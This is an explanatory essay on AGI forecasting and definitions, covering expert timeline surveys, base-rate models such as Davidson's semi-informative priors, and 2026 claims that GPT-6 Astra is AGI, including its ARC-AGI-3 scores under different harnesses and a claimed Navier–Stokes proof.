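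80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that there are only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses". All of these groups have brought their dates forward in recent years. The median in AI Impacts' surveys moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, contrary to the old joke that AGI is always the same distance away. Such repeated movement in one direction may mean that forecasters react too little to new evidence, since a forecaster who can predict bringing a date forward soon should do it now. But the groups read the same news and each other's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

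### How AI Futures gets its dates

The AI Futures Project explains its reasoning in more detail than most forecasters. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

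In August the AI Futures Project added a simple model based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the excess over normal speed, which is 1 if programmers work twice as fast with AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder arrives. On these guesses, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028.

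The date moves to autumn 2027 if the present speed-up was 4, as a survey of Anthropic's staff suggested, and to spring 2030 if it was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value.

Two other methods, one based on time horizons and the other on revenue, gave similar dates. The group found this somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

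By November, Lifland and his colleagues all thought a fully superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. The main reason for the change was METR's very uncertain estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction of the change but thinks people should have made much of it months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

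Naam argues that such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, but grants that the forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate". Even if they are right again, their 2027 date is for a machine that does AI research, and they use a separate milestone for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### Reasoning from base rates

One can also ignore the experts and ask how often this kind of effort succeeds. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for events with an unknown but constant chance of happening. One adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the real trials, and the share of successes in that total is the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed.

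AI research began as a field in 1956. If each year counts as a trial, there have been 70 failures. With the two imaginary trials, that makes one success in 72, so the chance of AGI next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. The chance of ten more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

which leaves a chance of about 12% that AGI will arrive within ten years.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows what is wrong with this. The rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial, so someone using it in 1956 would have expected AGI within a year with 50% confidence and within ten years with 91%. Davidson lets the forecaster choose a more sensible starting chance. If this is 1 in *X*, and *n* years have passed without success, then in the simplest version of his model the chance of success within the next *m* years is

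*m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. Davidson compares AGI with other ambitious technologies that scientists have seriously tried to build, and arrives at a starting chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The table applies the formula starting from 2026.

| Starting chance | First year of serious effort | Chance within a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
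| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 2000 | 3.6% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 1956 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 2000 | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 300 | 1956 | 0.3% | 2.6% |

The starting date matters much more under Laplace's rule than with a low starting chance, which makes a few decades of failure unsurprising. If the yearly chance starts at 1 in 300, seventy years without AGI reduce it only to 1 in 370. So people who reject AGI because researchers have failed for seventy years give those failures too much weight. As Davidson says, anyone who uses this method and gets a very low probability must have assumed from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

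The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. If each doubling of the computation in the largest training run is a trial, there had been about 69 by the time of Grok 4, starting from an early neural network of the 1950s that took roughly a million FLOP to train. That is nearly the same number of failures as before. But if computation keeps growing fourfold a year, the next ten years will contain 20 trials instead of ten, and Laplace's rule gives a 22% chance of AGI instead of 12%. Under Davidson's central assumptions in 2021, counting years gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 and counting computation gave 15%. He combined several versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8%. Other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

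A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of Davidson's model, called the model useless because research has no clear "first trial". Davidson replies to this sort of objection that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over how much effort AGI might require. This seems fair, but the model deliberately leaves out everything researchers have achieved. Davidson describes its user as someone who went into isolation in 1956 and hears each year only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI hasn't arrived. Similarly, if you know only that some climbers have been on a mountain for 70 hours, you can't say much about when they will reach the top, and if you can see them through a telescope, you should rely mostly on what you see.

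### What a forecast adds

A reader who has examined the premises directly has already seen evidence that experts use in their forecasts. If an expert expects AGI by 2032 because of METR's time horizons and the growth of computation, a reader who has weighed that evidence shouldn't move their own estimate all the way to the expert's date, because that would count the same evidence twice.

Forecasts are still informative when the forecaster knows things you don't, as people who work with unreleased models do. If most researchers disagree with you, you have probably missed an argument, and it's worth finding out what it is. But we can't measure how accurate AGI forecasters usually are because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, none of these forecasts has come true or definitively failed in a way that would let us calibrate the rest. A forecast of AGI therefore justifies adjusting your own estimate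 somewhat, but not replacing it.

A reader also has to account for whatever a forecast leaves out. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so it does not assess the persistence premise. For example, a reader might accept a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by a certain date on that condition, but think there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to miss it. The reader's overall probability should then be 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

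## Has general intelligence already arrived?

Several prominent people claimed in 2026 that AGI already existed, but they meant very different things by the term, and some did not define it. If AGI did already exist, forecasting it would be pointless, and we would know that people can build such a machine.

### Who says yes

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted that "AGI has arrived". He had said much the same in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). He defined AGI then as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but didn't mention this test in September (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). A financial analyst interviewed for Roytburg's article thought Astra could create such a company in theory, but called this "a hypothetical" until someone builds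 one with an AI model. Huang has a financial interest in the claim, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that "we're into the AGI era now". He expected that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", which is partly a prediction about how people will use the term "AGI". Brockman said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that it hadn't happened that way.

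Seven months before Astra, four academics at the University of California, San Diego reached a similar conclusion in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that generally intelligent machines exist "by reasonable standards" when we compare them fairly with people and avoid a bias towards human ways of thinking.

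Their demand for fair comparisons is reasonable, since no one person could match the best lawyer, the best poet and the best chemist. Their case rests on behaviour, and some critics object that it treats people and language models as similar black boxes, although engineers designed the models and know that they work by predicting tokens. If we judge intelligence by behaviour, the way a system works matters only if it affects what the system will do on tasks that nobody has tried, and it may well do so. For example, we can safely assume that a stranger who can draft a contract will also remember tomorrow what we told them today, but we can't assume this about a model.

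### Who says no

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

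Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of these tasks require something closer to superintelligence. This seems right about the screenplay. Hardly any well-educated adults could write it, so a machine's failure to do so is weak evidence that it falls short of the human level.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he was sceptical of Brockman's claim. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6 to move some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This is one anecdote about the model before Astra, though it illustrates a common complaint.

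Halperin also argues from interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about a point to interest rates after inflation. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, these rates should be near 10%, but they are far below that, and Astra's release barely moved them. However, low rates are only evidence that investors don't expect AI to transform the economy. Investors could be wrong, or AGI could exist and still be too expensive or too unreliable to have that effect.

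### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Astra had just achieved a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test, but ARC Prize also declined to call it AGI. The test consists of 135 small computer games. On each turn the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to find out what the actions do, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

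*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the test, explains that ten members of the public tried each game, and that ARC Prize used a game only if at least two of them finished it. So the statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people finished each game, though a typical person might fail quite a few.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the machine needs:

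level score = (human baseline ÷ machine's actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. A machine that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A machine that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

Later levels count for more, since the first is deliberately easy. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on, which adds up to 15. Suppose that a machine matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is

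(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25%) ÷ 15 = 25%.

The final score is the average over the games. A model could therefore score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people need, or by matching people on some levels and failing the rest. ARC Prize has found that the best models are closer to the second pattern. Once they figure out how a game works, they usually play it about as efficiently as a person.

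When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%.

### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, which differ in what the model retains between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

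| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. Astra did much better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. That comparison is misleading because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

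Whether memory supplied by a harness counts as the system's own ability is debatable. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system stores memories in its parameters or in a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Using this harness also lets ARC Prize compare different companies' models on equal terms.

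A chess player who forgot all their thoughts after every move and had only a card of notes to go by would play worse, but it would be odd to say that they had become less intelligent. ARC Prize's human players kept their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter seems the fairer basis for comparing Astra with people. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the more general argument that if a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook just as other people rely on memory, the notebook is part of his mind.

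But a harness can also contain its designers' own solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one built by researchers who had seen some of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another with or without the harness. Most of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to the researchers. OpenAI's adapter instead stores what Astra itself has worked out, and it isn't designed for these games. A reasonable rule is that memory counts as the system's own if the system fills it without help and can use the same memory for other tasks. By this rule, 99.9% is a fair score for Astra together with OpenAI's software.

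With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But it was much more expensive than a person. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished.

ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and TNW (2026) reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop thinks there isn't enough evidence yet. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill that people can learn. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike starting a business or raising a child, so a machine could succeed at them, as the definition clearly requires, and still fail at other tasks. ARC Prize said this when it released the test, so it hasn't raised its standard since then.

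### Astra and older tests

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares Astra with various tests that researchers have proposed. The society, an academic group, says none of these tests is generally accepted.

The oldest test is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. The society cites only evidence from earlier GPT models for this test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges who had five minutes to chat with a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona. This is good evidence that the model could hold a short conversation, but five minutes is too little time to find out whether it could learn a job. The society also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace test,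 in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it.

Other tests on the society's list involve physical or long-term work. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the robot student test, it has to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures what share of human jobs machines can do acceptably. Astra is software, so the coffee test would test the robot it controlled as much as Astra itself.

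The results closest to Nilsson's test are for computer work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored a little under 60% on both Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 4.0, and about 41% on AutomationBench. These scores don't convert directly into a share of jobs, but they suggest that Astra still fails many tasks like those office workers and programmers do.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* grades systems by level rather than giving a simple yes or no. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a "competent" AGI must at least match the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one must reach the 90th percentile. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, because employers don't hire translators, for example, at random from the population. The paper's 2025 update rated existing systems as "emerging" AGI, the level below competent.

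### Ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), including Marcus, tried to replace such general descriptions with a number. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological theory of human abilities, and adapt the tests psychologists give to people. They divide general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

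| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These 2025 scores are now out of date, but they may still be the latest available, because *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) used them.

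GPT-5's total doesn't mean it was 57% of the way to AGI, because equal weights treat the abilities as if they were interchangeable, and a system may need all of them at once. Surgery in 1953 left Henry Molaison unable to form new long-term memories of events. He could still hold a conversation, but he forgot people soon after meeting them. Someone who lost only the ability to store long-term memories could score 90% on this scale, yet could do few jobs without constant help.

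Aguilera Briones points out that Hendrycks and colleagues had to make several choices that the psychological theory doesn't settle, including how to weight the abilities and under what conditions to test memory. The choice of conditions raises the question about harnesses again. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test each ability directly, so that a system can't use a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. If an assistant writes notes and rereads them every morning, its employer might think it has a good memory, while a psychologist might conclude that it reads quickly but has no memory.

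The definition deliberately leaves out physical skills such as movement and touch. This is defensible for a measure of the mind, but a system could score 100% without being able to make coffee.

### New mathematics

Astra's supporters can also point to mathematics. In September 2026, within days of Huang's post, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then helped verify it by turning it into a form a computer can check.

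On 10 September, AGI Society said the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. A computer can check that every step follows, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem. The Clay Institute also requires a solution to be published and then generally accepted two years later, so OpenAI can't win the prize before late 2028. The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October also need independent scrutiny, especially those without formal proofs.

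If the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, it is hard to argue that language models only repeat what people have written. But people chose the problem, and they had written a precise statement of it decades earlier. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models need enough knowledge of a subject and an exact way to check answers, and mathematics offers both. Inventing a fruitful concept, or noticing that everyone has been asking the wrong question, is a different kind of novelty, which ARC Prize is still working out how to test for.

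AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. One model found the proof and another scored 99.9% on the games, so neither has shown both abilities. This matters if AGI has to be a single machine, but less so on a definition like AI Impacts', which counts what a set of systems can do together.

Proofs are also weak evidence about whether a model can learn on the job. Brockman says that OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions telling its models how the company does things, and that Astra now works better without some of them. This suggests that Astra adapts to unfamiliar work better than earlier models did. A better test would be to give a model the same job for three months and see whether, like a new employee, it needs less help at the end than at the beginning.

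### The word and the facts

| Definition or test | Verdict | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues: no, GPT-5 scores 57% | October 2025 |
| Does as well as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Google DeepMind: not yet | 2025 |
| Is generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" | Chen and colleagues: yes | February 2026 |
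| Can create a company worth $1 billion | Huang: yes | March 2026 |
| None given | Huang: yes, Astra | September 2026 |
| "Most people's AGI threshold" | Brockman: crossed by the previous, present or next model | September 2026 |
| Can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | ARC Prize: doesn't claim this for Astra | September 2026 |

Much of this dispute is about what "AGI" means. Huang and Marcus could agree on all of Astra's test scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI. More experiments can't settle whether a general intelligence needs hands, whether it has to match an average adult or an expert, or whether a notebook counts as memory. Huang seems to have partly accepted this, since TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that shortly before his post he had called the term effectively meaningless.

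Other parts of the dispute are factual, such as whether the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, whether Astra would get better at a job over three months, and whether its users have to rescue it as often as they would a human colleague.

If AGI means a machine that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, it has probably not arrived. Learning a job and exercising judgement are cognitive tasks, and nobody has shown that Astra can do them as well as people. In METR's latest tests, models were still noticeably weaker at work that requires judgement. Companies' unreleased models may be closer to AGI in this sense than Astra is.

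Someone who prefers a weaker definition can reasonably say that AGI is already here. But they can't then assume that it will have the effects people expect from the stronger kind, such as doing nearly everyone's job.
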